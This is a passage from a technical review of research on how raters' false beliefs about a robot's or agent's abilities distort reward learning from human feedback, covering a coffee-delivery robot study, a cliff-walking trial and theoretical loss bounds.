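| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

Participants expected more spills from the humanoid, the reverse of what the researchers had programmed. They may have thought that legs are less steady than wheels, but the questionnaire did not cover their reasons. Their guesses were wrong only in that they differed from probabilities the researchers had chosen, which participants could not have worked out from the pictures.

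Participants then rated seven demonstrations, which varied in whether the day was sunny or rainy, whether the robot carried the umbrella, and whether there was a spill. Gong (2022) reports eight demonstrations in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, a doctoral dissertation that describes the same study. The humanoid group gave low ratings when the robot went through the rain without an umbrella or carried one in the sun. The wheeled group gave fewer low ratings.

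The researchers kept the number of demonstrations small so that participants would not learn much about the robot as they went along, because GeReL assumes that the rater's beliefs are fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several other methods for learning rewards from fallible people also assume that their behaviour does not change over time.

### Which method agreed with the raters

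Gong and Zhang ran GeReL and its fixed-belief version separately on each participant's ratings. GeReL generally inferred a higher expected chance of a spill for the humanoid and more concern about the humanoid getting wet, both of which matched the questionnaire. The fixed-belief version inferred more concern about the wheeled robot getting wet, which contradicted participants' answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose a spill loses 10 points and a rater thinks the humanoid has a 40% chance of spilling if it uses the umbrella. The rater then expects using the umbrella to lose 4 points on average. If the rater considers using the umbrella and getting wet equally good, getting wet must also lose 4 points. But if the true chance of a spill is 10%, an algorithm that assumes the rater knows this will infer that getting wet loses only 1 point.

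Another rater thinks the wheeled robot has a 20% chance of spilling and considers the two options equally good. This rater's penalty for getting wet is 2 points, but if the true chance of spilling is 50%, the algorithm will infer a penalty of 5. The raters were actually more concerned for the humanoid, by 4 points to 2, but the algorithm will conclude that they were more concerned for the wheeled robot, by 5 to 1.

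The study is weak evidence that GeReL can do this reliably with real people. Only 24 raters remained, and both p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for testing two questions would lower the threshold to 0.025, and neither result would pass. GeReL and the questionnaire agreed on two comparisons between groups, but random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

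GeReL also had only seven ratings from each participant, too few to determine a person's beliefs about every action in the up to 64 situations that six yes-or-no features allow. GeReL's estimates for each participant must therefore depend heavily on its starting assumptions.

The researchers treated the questionnaire answers as the participants' true beliefs and preferences. A participant's single answer about a wet robot may poorly predict how much they care about the robot getting wet when they watch it deliver coffee. The questions may also have affected the ratings by drawing attention to umbrellas and rain just before the demonstrations.

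It is also hard to tell how much of the difference in ratings came from beliefs, because the robot's appearance changed what people wanted as well as what they expected. A cleaner test would randomly assign people different beliefs about the same robot. A larger experiment later took this approach with a cliff-walking game.

### Do people rate in the way GeReL assumes?

GeReL needs its rating formula to separate values from beliefs. Gong and Zhang did not test the formula itself, and there are reasons to doubt that people follow it.

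The formula can give a low rating to perfect behaviour. If the goal is up and to the right, moving up may be just as good as moving right, so the imagined policy gives each a probability of about 0.5. A trajectory consisting only of such moves would have an expected rating of only about 2.5 out of 5, even though the robot made no mistakes. The researchers normalised participants' ratings to make them comparable, but this does not fix the problem when some trajectories have more equally good options than others.

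The formula also depends only on the robot's actions, and not directly on their results. If the robot spills the coffee on its last step, the predicted rating is the same as for the same actions without a spill. Most people would probably rate the spill lower. GeReL could only account for the lower rating by changing its estimate of the rater's values or beliefs, or by treating that rating as noise.

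In the virtual dog experiment, people rated the same step differently depending on how well the dog had performed before. GeReL cannot represent this because it compares every action with the best policy the rater can imagine, regardless of how skilled the rater expects the robot to be. It might infer that the rater's values had changed when only the rater's expectations of the robot's skill had.

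How much such errors matter depends on their form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when an algorithm learns rewards from demonstrations in an environment with continuous actions, a tiny error in its model of the demonstrator can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof uses a demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

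They also proved a more encouraging result, which requires that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward increases, it does not become more attractive again as that reward increases further. Under a precise version of this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the demonstrator's real behaviour and the model, so halving the difference halves this upper limit. Experiments with simulated biases and with human demonstrations of a lunar landing game supported the idea that small modelling errors usually cause small reward errors.

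This result gives some hope that GeReL could work with an approximate formula, but it does not apply directly to GeReL. Hong and colleagues studied demonstrations and assumed that a correct model would lead to a single best reward function. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that, with GeReL, different combinations of values and beliefs may explain the ratings equally well.

### Later methods for separating values from beliefs

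Gong's dissertation extends the approach from ratings to comparisons and from small grids to continuous movement. The new method, PrefBias, uses one neural network for the rater's reward function and another for their beliefs. It scores each clip as follows:

score = total reward + log(probability the rater gives to what happened)

Suppose two clips have total rewards of 3 and 2. If the rater thinks the first clip's events had a 10% chance of happening and the second's had a 50% chance, the scores are about 0.7 and 1.3. The rater then has about a 35% chance of choosing the first clip, compared with 73% under the standard preference model. This is a questionable account of how people choose, since it implies that raters dislike a good result merely because it was unlikely.

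Gong tested PrefBias only on simulated raters. In one task, a robot could reach its goal through an icy corridor or a sandy one. It could handle ice but might get stuck in sand, while the rater thought ice was risky and sand was safe, though sometimes slow. PEBBLE, an existing method that assumes the rater's beliefs are correct, came close to the best policy early in training, but the rater's comparisons later led it to switch to the sandy corridor. With 800 comparisons, PrefBias learned to use the icy corridor and matched an algorithm that had access to the true reward.

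PrefBias was less successful on harder tasks. In a lunar landing game with a wind that the rater didn't know about, neither PrefBias nor PEBBLE came close to the algorithm with the true reward. PrefBias did better than PEBBLE with a simulated hopping robot and cheetah, but its results on the robot varied widely. It also learned the rater's beliefs more accurately when it started from an estimate of the true dynamics than from random values. That starting point would help with raters who are only slightly mistaken, but perhaps less with those who are badly wrong.

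Marklund and Van Roy take a simpler approach that does not require a full account of the rater's beliefs. Their model scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it and then adding the rater's estimate of the reward still to come:

score = total reward in the clip + expected future reward from its last situation

The algorithm represents a rater's beliefs only through an estimate of future reward, which it learns along with the reward function. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two raters wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but only one thought it could pass through a wall and reappear on the other side. They made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It would have shown which squares the mistaken rater thought were promising, but not directly what that rater believed.

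Reaching an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 this way took about 15,000 choices between three-step clips. A person would need 12 to 21 hours to make that many choices about a grid of 25 squares, at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported. Marklund and Van Roy had made the task harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended on the same square. Learning was faster when they instead used only these pairs, because the rater expects the same future from both clips and the two estimates cancel out. A developer could therefore choose pairs of clips that end in the same situation, without modelling beliefs.

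Marklund and Van Roy suggest that their score could also serve as a model of ratings, and that researchers could compare it with GeReL's formula. One advantage of their score is that it accounts for what happens in a clip as well as the robot's actions. If a clip shows coffee on the floor, the rating gives some information about whether the rater dislikes spills, whatever they believed about umbrellas beforehand.

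Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) applied joint modelling to demonstrations of more complex movement in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimating an expert's rewards and beliefs together in simulated robot-control tasks. A setting in their method determines how accurate it assumes the expert's beliefs to be. They note that without an assumption like this, the method could not tell whether an expert chose an action because its reward was high or because the expert was too optimistic about where it would lead. The method performed well when it assumed that the expert's beliefs were highly accurate, whereas GeReL was built for experts whose beliefs are inaccurate.

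### Uses with language models

Some work on language models also estimates raters' reliability along with their preferences, but not their beliefs about AI capabilities. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses an algorithm that takes several people's judgements of the same pairs of replies and estimates both the true preference for each pair and how reliable each person is. For every rater, the algorithm builds a table of how often they would give each answer for each possible true preference.

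Such a table can show that a rater consistently errs in one direction, but not why. If one rater wrongly thinks a chatbot can search the web, the algorithm may learn to give that rater's answers less weight. If most raters share the belief, the algorithm would probably take their answers as the true preference and treat the better-informed raters as unreliable.

Lang and Forré propose something closer to GeReL, using a large AI model to represent the rater's beliefs about what another system has done. They suggest, for example, prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, but say it is unclear whether this would change the model's internal workings in the right way. They did not test the proposal. Dandekar and colleagues, who study raters' beliefs about a system's skill, also leave it to future research to develop algorithms that reduce the effect of false beliefs.

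## A cliff-walking game: do false beliefs cause the change in feedback?

In the coffee-delivery study, the robot's appearance changed both what people expected of it and what they wanted for it. Shaheen and colleagues tried to change only people's beliefs. In their randomised trial, published in August 2026 at IJCAI, a large AI conference, 211 participants planned routes for the same character with the same goal, but read different descriptions of the ground it would walk on.

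### Planning routes that nobody walks

The game is a version of cliff walking, a standard teaching example in reinforcement learning. A character named Elfie the Elf must cross a 6-by-12 grid to reach a cookie without falling into any of the 12 to 25 holes. The researchers calculated the best routes for two kinds of ground, stable and slippery. On both, Elfie loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the cookie and loses 100 for falling. She always goes where she intends to on stable ground, but on slippery ground she has a one in three chance of slipping towards a hole when she is on a tile next to it.

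The best route depends heavily on whether the ground is slippery. Walking past a hole adds no risk on stable ground, but on slippery ground each step beside a hole loses about 33 points on average, far more than a detour of several steps would. Two people who want the cookie equally and fear the holes equally should therefore choose different routes if they disagree about whether the ground is slippery.

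Participants never saw Elfie walk any of the routes. A fall or a safe crossing would have given them evidence about the ground and could have changed their beliefs partway through the experiment. The researchers told participants they would judge only plans, and excluded anyone who failed three attempts at two questions about this.

Participants first saw pictures of two landscapes, one with dry yellow grass and the other with ice and snow. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of these landscapes for the rest of the experiment. Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two example routes and drew some routes of their own. The researchers used these responses to adjust for differences between participants that existed before the main part of the experiment.

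Participants then read one of two randomly assigned versions of a text that began "We have received more information!" The safe version, headed "Relax: Stable Ground!", described the cliff edges as completely safe. The danger version opened with "BE CAREFUL!" and described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Neither version recommended a route, because the researchers wanted to change participants' beliefs without telling them what to do.

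After reading the text, participants again rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route close to the cliff edges, from 1 (least likely) to 5 (most likely). This single rating was the trial's measure of belief.

### One score for three kinds of feedback

Participants then played three games in random order, with five scored maps in each. In the comparison game, they chose between a route suited to stable ground and one suited to slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to improve it. In the intervention game, they could place up to five obstacles. Elfie's plan stayed the same up to each obstacle and changed after it. Three of the five starting routes in the correction and intervention games clashed with the landscape, so that participants would have a reason to change them.

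Researchers had already found ways to treat such different responses alike. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off as choices that all reveal something about one reward function. Shaheen and colleagues used the fact that every game ended with a route. They measured how far each route was from the best routes for each kind of ground, using dynamic time warping, a method that matches up the points of two paths even if one path is longer. They then combined the distances:

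score = (distance from stable-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2

The constant 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the grid. Suppose the best routes for the two kinds of ground are also 125 apart on some map. A participant who settles on the stable-ground route scores (0 + 125 − 125) / 2 = 0, and one who settles on the slippery-ground route scores (125 + 125 − 0) / 2 = 125. Higher scores therefore mean more cautious feedback. The researchers averaged the distances over the five maps in each game and rescaled the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

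### From the text to the belief to the feedback

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the text, the outcome is the feedback, and the intermediate step is the belief that Elfie will slip. The researchers estimated the indirect effect, the part that passes through this belief, by multiplying the text's effect on the slip rating by the change in feedback associated with each unit of the rating. The direct effect is the difference in feedback between people who read different texts but gave the same slip rating. In linear models such as these, the two effects add up to the total effect of the text (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024, *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*).

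The table shows, in standard deviations, the effects of reading the safe version instead of the danger version. Each total is the sum of the two effects.

| | Grassy landscape (stable) | Icy landscape (slippery) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the text on the slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of slip rating | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, with 95% interval | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
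| Direct effect | −0.475 (p = 0.021) | −0.662 (p < 0.001) |
| Total effect | −1.07 | −0.99 |

In the grassy landscape, the safe text lowered the slip rating by about 1.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation drop was associated with feedback that was 0.448 less cautious. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of about −0.59. Neither interval for the indirect effect includes zero, which supports the idea that the text changed feedback partly by changing beliefs.

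The researchers found no significant difference between the landscapes. The estimated gap in the indirect effect was −0.267, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102. They conclude that the effect is robust to what people see, but the interval includes gaps larger than the entire indirect effect in the grassy landscape. It is fairer to say that the effect appeared in both landscapes and may have been stronger in one.

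In the icy landscape, feedback also became slightly less cautious, by 0.17 standard deviations between the first game and the third, even though participants had seen no new evidence about the ground. They may have grown tired, become more comfortable with the game, or begun to forget the warning. Methods such as GeReL assume that a rater's beliefs stay fixed, so they could wrongly attribute this kind of drift to the rater's values.

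### How much of the effect was belief?

The total effect is the most certain result. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so a difference of about one standard deviation in feedback must come from the text. The division into indirect and direct effects is less certain because they could not randomise belief. To link belief to feedback, they had to compare people who had read the same text but gave different slip ratings.

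Those people may have differed in other ways. A nervous person might expect more slips and also want a wide margin around holes even when the risk is small. That would make belief look more influential than it was. Schuler and colleagues warn that randomly assigning the cause does not remove this problem. The baseline measures help, because a nervous person would probably also have drawn cautious routes at the start, but they may not capture every difference.

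Errors in measuring belief would have the opposite effect. A rating from 1 to 5 is a crude measure of what someone thinks about a whole grid, and any part of the belief that it misses will be counted in the direct effect. Schuler and colleagues give an example in which a measure with a reliability of 0.80, often considered acceptable, makes the indirect effect about 20% too small. If that applied to the grassy landscape, the true indirect effect would be about −0.74 and the direct effect about −0.33.

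Another difficulty arises when the intermediate measure mainly checks whether the text worked. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that the estimates became unstable when the manipulation was very successful and the check was very accurate. If everyone who reads the danger text gives a 5 and everyone who reads the safe text gives a 1, the rating provides no information beyond which text a person read. The cliff-walking trial was some way from this extreme. A gap of 1.3 standard deviations between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 between text and rating, which leaves plenty of variation among people who read the same text.

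Participants may also have followed the text without believing it. Someone who has just read that edges are dangerous can guess which routes the researchers expect, and can repeat the warning in the slip rating. Compliance could therefore inflate both the indirect and direct effects. The text changed slip ratings less in the icy landscape than in the grassy one, yet it changed feedback almost as much, which might hint at compliance. Perhaps some people who saw ice and read that it was safe chose the short route while still doubting the text. But the difference between the landscapes could be chance.

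Other research suggests that compliance is unlikely to explain everything. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that tested the effect of openly signalling to participants what the researchers expected. On average, the signals moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the effects varied a lot, and the predicted range for a new study was −0.46 to 0.89. The total effects in the cliff-walking trial are a little outside this range, but the direct effects fall within it. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence from experimental economics and conclude that the problem is usually limited and good design can normally deal with it.

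The texts described the ground but also set a mood, with phrases such as "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!" A warning in capital letters might make people care more about falls without changing how likely they think a fall is. Shaheen and colleagues kept the stated goal the same but did not measure how strongly participants wanted to avoid holes compared with saving steps. If the warning changed that balance, part of the direct effect would be a change in values. A neutral text giving only the chance of a slip would have been a cleaner test. The researchers also mention that routes may be harder to plan on dangerous ground, but they did not examine this.

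### Would a different kind of feedback help?

A developer who suspects that raters hold false beliefs might try asking for feedback in another form. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) mention correcting biases as one potential benefit of combining sources of feedback. They tested six types, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, in ten simulated environments. But they generated all the feedback by computer from the true rewards and added random errors, so their results can't show what happens when one person's false belief affects every type of feedback they give.

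In the cliff-walking trial, Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and interventions, either in how belief related to feedback or in the direct effect of the text (all p-values were at least 0.428 in the grassy landscape and 0.120 in the icy one). They conclude that switching from one type of feedback to another would not remove the risk from false beliefs. Combining the types wouldn't cancel the error either if a belief pushes all of them in the same direction. For example, a person who thinks the edge is slippery will choose the long route in a comparison, drag a short route away from the edge in a correction, and block it with an obstacle in an intervention.

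Belief may still affect some types of feedback more than others. A real difference can fail to reach significance, especially when the researchers split 211 people between two landscapes. The three games were also quite similar, since each let participants express a preference for one route over another. In the intervention game, participants used obstacles to steer Elfie's plan, whereas an off switch would have stopped her. The trial did not include numerical ratings or written comments. A comment such as "too close to the edge, she'll slip" would at least reveal the belief behind the judgement.

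### From the game to reward learning

About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, 97% had ties to Arizona State University, and the average age was 20. Most had little or no familiarity with AI. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the texts fair within this narrow group, but the effect could be larger or smaller among professional raters who know a system well.

The two texts were also nearly opposite, with one describing the edges as completely safe and the other as dangerous. Most misconceptions about real systems are probably subtler, such as thinking that a robot slips one time in ten when it slips one time in five. The trial does not show how a difference of that size would affect feedback.

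The texts described the ground, not Elfie's abilities. Participants had no reason to think about how well she could balance or keep to a plan, whereas Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the system's skill. Neither belief was false in the usual sense, because nobody ever walked on the ground. But a false belief should have the same effect on feedback, as with the virtual dog.

Suppose the ground is stable, but a participant who read the danger text prefers a 17-step route to an 11-step route that passes several holes. The shorter route is better by 6 points. An algorithm that assumes matched dynamics might infer from this choice that squares near holes carry a total penalty of more than 6 points.

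Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward function on their data, so nobody knows how large this error would be in practice. Hong and colleagues proved a limit on reward errors for demonstrations that also covers false beliefs about dynamics, but they point out that some environments greatly amplify small errors in a learned reward. A penalty near holes would do no harm on a map with a wide path through the middle, but it could send Elfie on a long detour if the only short path ran along an edge.

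## A self-driving car: what skill should raters assume?

The texts in the cliff-walking trial changed what people believed about the ground, while Dandekar and colleagues studied what raters believe about the skill of the system they are training. They asked whether these beliefs affect raters' preferences, and which beliefs would produce the best results. They posted their theory in June 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

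Their leading example is the car on the cliff road. Suppose again that the fast cliff road is worth 10 points to a flawless driver but only 2 to a car that sometimes slips, and that the slow road is worth 7 to both. A rater who sees a clip of the car turning onto the cliff road can't tell from the clip whether to assume a flawless driver or one that sometimes slips.

### Judging against a perfect driver

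One option is to assume perfect driving. The regret-based preference model, which Knox and colleagues introduced, works this way. The regret of an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, assuming perfect decisions from then on. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and people tend to prefer the clip with less regret:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

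For a flawless driver, the fast road has a regret of 0 and the slow road 3. The model therefore predicts a 95% chance that a rater prefers the fast road, regardless of which car is in the clip.

Regret measures the quality of a decision, while return also depends on luck. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high return, but buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues use a similar problem to show what a learning algorithm can fail to learn if raters compare returns. A safe action always yields 0. A risky action wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise, so it is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. Raters who compare returns without making mistakes will prefer a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their choices don't show whether the risk is worth taking. Raters who compare regret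 switch from the safe action to the risky one when the prize passes 10.

Adding a constant to the reward causes another problem. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it gained 1 point per step instead, its best strategy would be to avoid the goal forever. But the difference in return between two clips of equal length would be the same, so comparisons based on return could not distinguish the two tasks. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret avoid both problems. With unlimited comparisons covering every pair of clips, regret-based comparisons always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

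The researchers also tested which model fits real people better. They taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants drove the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The final dataset contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these preferences better than the return model did, but it left much of people's behaviour unexplained. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual choice, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. When the researchers trained policies on large sets of these preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving. With small sets, the regret model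 did so more often.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour. The delivery game made this somewhat hard, because Knox and colleagues designed it so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route. Forming accurate beliefs about skill was easier, because the van always moved as its driver intended and participants had learned this by driving it.

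Marklund and Van Roy object that reward learning based on regret also needs raters to have correct beliefs about the environment and the best policy. They find this hard to accept, since one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people can't make well. In their treasure example, a rater wrongly believes that the grid wraps around. An algorithm that assumes the rater knows the real grid will infer from the rater's choices that there is a large reward on the left.

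### Replacing the perfect driver with an imagined one

Dandekar and colleagues keep the idea that people judge decisions, but drop the assumption that everyone has a perfect driver in mind. In their belief-based preference model, a rater judges each action by its advantage under the policy that they imagine the system will follow:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(imagined advantage of A − imagined advantage of B)))

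The imagined advantage of a clip is the sum of the advantages of its actions. If the rater imagines a perfect driver, this formula gives the same answer as the regret model.

On the cliff road, a rater who imagines a flawless driver still has a 95% chance of choosing the fast road. The chance falls to 27% if the rater imagines a driver for whom the fast road is worth 6, and to below 1% if the rater correctly imagines the car that slips. All three raters want the same things and agree about the road, so they disagree only about how the car will drive on it.

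The belief-based model is closely related to Marklund and Van Roy's proposed score, which adds a rater's estimate of future reward to the reward in the clip. When chance plays no part and later rewards count in full, the advantage of a step is its reward plus the value of the new situation minus the value of the old one. Adding up the advantages in a clip cancels every value except those at its start and end. If two clips start in the same place, their starting values also cancel in the comparison, so the two models predict the same choices.

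The belief-based model and Marklund and Van Roy's score can disagree when luck affects the outcome. Suppose the car takes a corner too fast and happens to stay on the road. In the belief-based model, the rating depends on the decision to take the corner at that speed, while Marklund and Van Roy's score gives credit for the safe result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the researchers ask the question. A developer who wants raters to judge decisions may therefore need to tell them so.

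A rater's beliefs about the car's skill matter less when the rater sees all the consequences of a decision. If the clip continues until the car reaches its destination, the rater doesn't have to guess whether it will fall. But one safe arrival doesn't show that the next drive will be safe, so a rater judging the decision still needs some idea of how often the car slips.

### Which beliefs would be best?

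The belief-based model describes how people may choose. Dandekar and colleagues also claim that, if the aim is to train a good system, raters should choose according to the beliefs that lead training to the best policy it can reach. That policy may be far from perfect, because the system may have poor sensors, a small neural network or too little training data.

They illustrate the claim with a choice between a safe action and a risky one, much like Knox and colleagues' problem. Here, however, the chance of winning depends on how well the agent plays after taking the risk. Suppose that a win is worth 10 points, a loss costs 10, and the safe action is worth 0. If the agent wins with probability p, the risky action is worth:

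10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

The risk is worth taking only if the agent wins more than half the time. On average, it gains 2 points for an agent that wins 60% of the time and loses 2 points for one that wins 40%. Raters will recommend the risk to both agents if they assume perfect play and to neither if they expect hopeless play.

The relevant probability is the agent's chance of winning after training. An agent might win 30% of the time now and 70% once it has learned to play. A rater who judges by its current skill would steer it towards the safe action, and the agent would never use the skill it could have gained. Ratings based on current skill, like those in the dog experiment, can still guide gradual improvement if the trainer keeps updating them. Developers who collect comparisons once and train on them for a long time need raters to anticipate the agent's later skill.

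The agent's final skill is hard to forecast because it depends on the algorithm, the amount of training and the raters' own preferences. Even the developers may not know in advance whether it will win 40% or 60% of the time. But in this game, raters only need to know whether the agent will win more than half the time. A rater who expects it to win 95% of the time still gives the right advice if it wins 60%. A rater who expects 49% gives the wrong advice if it wins 51%, but the mistake loses only 0.2 points.

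### A limit on the damage

Dandekar and colleagues use the term "agent-labeler disagreement" for the gap between a rater's beliefs and the ideal ones. Let δ be the largest gap in the expected value of any action in any situation. They derive an upper limit on how much worse the trained policy can be than the one that ideal beliefs would produce:

loss ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a mistake that loses δ points at every step has a total loss of δ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 10δ. If γ rises to 0.99, the distant future counts for more and the total loss is 100δ.

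Whether 10 is a small loss depends on the task. If an agent can earn between 0 and 1 point per step and γ is 0.9, it can never earn more than 10 points in total. A limit of 10 would then be useless to the developer, but a δ of 0.05 would guarantee that false beliefs reduce the total by no more than half a point. The limit also depends on the rater's worst error, even if it concerns a situation the agent rarely meets. A rater who is wrong by 5 points about driving in a sandstorm would have a limit of 50, although the actual loss might be close to zero in a city where sandstorms almost never happen.

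The formula covers only the loss from the rater's beliefs. It assumes that training produces the policy that the rater's preferences imply, so careless answers, missing comparisons or a poor learning algorithm could add to the loss. Two steps in the argument also need more support.

One step uses δ as a limit on the gap between the rater's beliefs and the true values of the trained policy. But δ measures the gap from the ideal beliefs, which only have to lead to the best policy and may be false. Suppose an agent will win the risky game 90% of the time, which makes the risk worth 8 points. A rater who expects it to win 51% of the time values the risk at only 0.2 points but still makes the right choice, so this belief can count as ideal. A rater who expects it to win 49% of the time values the risk at −0.2 points. These values differ by only 0.4, which gives a limit of 4 points on the loss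 when γ is 0.9, but the second rater would choose the safe action and lose 8 points.

The argument works only if we also assume that the ideal beliefs match the true values of the policy they produce. A 51% estimate then could not be ideal for an agent that wins 90% of the time, and the example would no longer break the limit. This assumption seems natural, but it makes the normative claim more demanding, because true beliefs would also have to be the ones that lead to the best policy.

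Even with this assumption, the limit is too low by a factor of two if a rater can misjudge two actions in the same situation. The argument for the limit, in the appendix to Dandekar and colleagues' paper, covers only errors in different situations. Suppose a car repeatedly chooses between a safe manoeuvre, which earns 1.8 points, and a risky one, which earns 0 on average. If γ is 0.9, always choosing the safe manoeuvre is worth 18 points. Choosing the risky one once and then always the safe one is worth 0.9 × 18, or 16.2.

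A rater might undervalue the safe manoeuvre by 1 point, at 17, and overvalue the risky one by 1 point, at 17.2. This rater therefore prefers the risky one. A car that follows this preference at every step earns nothing, a loss of 18 points, although δ is only 1 and the formula allows a loss of at most 10.

An older result allows for this. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee proved that if an agent's estimates of action values are wrong by at most ε, always choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ). The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* contain a short proof. Let L be the largest loss in any situation. The estimates can make the best action look worse by ε and another action look better by ε, so the agent may choose an action that is up to 2ε worse. After that, it can lose at most L more, discounted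 by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

With an error of 1 and γ at 0.9, this limit is 20, which is above the car's loss of 18. Doubling Dandekar and colleagues' limit would solve the problem for agents that always take the action the rater values most, if the ideal beliefs are also true. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because the possible damage shrinks in proportion to the rater's largest error.

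### Simulated raters who misjudge an agent's noise

Dandekar and colleagues also used simulated grid worlds to test the effect of false beliefs. They varied the noise in the agent's behaviour and, separately, how much noise the simulated raters believed there was. This let them compare raters who assumed the agent was perfect with raters whose beliefs matched the real noise.

They trained the agents with Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL). Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, designed this algorithm for preferences that follow the regret model. CPL skips the reward function and trains the policy directly, using a mathematical link between how good an action is and how often the best policy takes it:

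advantage of an action = α × log(probability of the action)

The link holds in a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its choices, where α is the strength of that reward. CPL adjusts the policy until the actions in preferred clips are more probable than those in rejected clips. For example, suppose an agent can only go left or right, and raters who compare single steps choose left 80% of the time. If α is 1, CPL will learn a policy that goes left 80% of the time.

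Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. They also prove that, whatever preferences it receives, it learns a policy that is best for some reward function. So if a rater prefers the slow road because they expect the car to slip, CPL will learn a policy that would suit a perfect driver who dislikes cliff roads. The slow road is still the right choice if the car really does slip, but if it doesn't, the rater's false belief has the same effect as a dislike of cliff roads that the rater never had.

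In the simulations, raters who assumed a perfect agent often produced worse policies than they could have with other beliefs, but knowing the agent's true noise did not always lead to better policies. When the noise was 0.1, raters who assumed perfection produced a score of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters who knew the true noise.

Matching might matter less when noise is low. Suppose that a noise of 0.1 makes one move in ten random, and that a quarter of the random moves beside a pit lead into it. Over five steps beside the pit, the agent has about a 12% chance of falling. If a fall loses 20 points, the short path loses about 2.4 points on average, while a detour loses 2. A rater who ignores the noise and recommends the short path therefore lowers the agent's average score by only 0.4 points compared with the detour. At a noise of 0.4, the chance of falling is about 41%, and the same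 advice lowers the average score by about 6 points.

This would explain a near-tie at a noise of 0.1, but not why the false belief did so much better. The training method may be part of the reason. Hejna and colleagues point out that when CPL has limited data, many policies can fit the preferences equally well, including some that favour actions missing from the data. Two sets of labels might therefore lead to very different behaviour in situations the clips did not cover. A simulated rater who assumes perfection may also separate good actions from bad ones more clearly, which would help the algorithm learn. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

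The effect of assuming perfection also depends on whether the system learns from its own mistakes after the raters have finished. Suppose an algorithm learns the regret of every action exactly, then trains the car by reinforcement learning to keep its total regret low. The slow road has a regret of 3. The fast road has none for a flawless driver, but this car slips on it, and each slip counts as a bad action. Its regret there averages 8 points, which is the 10 points a flawless driver would get minus the car's 2. Training would therefore lead the car to choose the slow road, even though every rater had assumed a perfect driver.

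This works because a policy's expected total regret equals how far it falls short of the best possible policy. Labels based on perfect driving can therefore train an imperfect car, as long as the comparisons cover its slips and the car experiences them during training. CPL has no later stage in which the agent tries things out and learns how often it slips. The grid-world experiments tested the raters' beliefs in a setting where nothing later in training would correct them, so the results may not carry over to methods with a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

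Developers of language models may have less reason to choose between return and regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a proof that the most common way of training language models on preferences is compatible with both. Hejna and colleagues note that such methods usually treat a whole reply as one step with one reward, even though conversations have many steps. Beliefs about later steps would matter more for a model that carries out a long plan, since its first action might be good only if it can complete the rest.

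### People compare drives after watching a video

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people for an experiment about a self-driving car, to test whether real people's preferences depend on their beliefs about skill. One group watched a video of safe driving, another watched a video of unsafe driving, and a control group watched no video. Each participant then gave their preferences on 15 pairs of drives. The final analysis included 138 people, 46 from each group.

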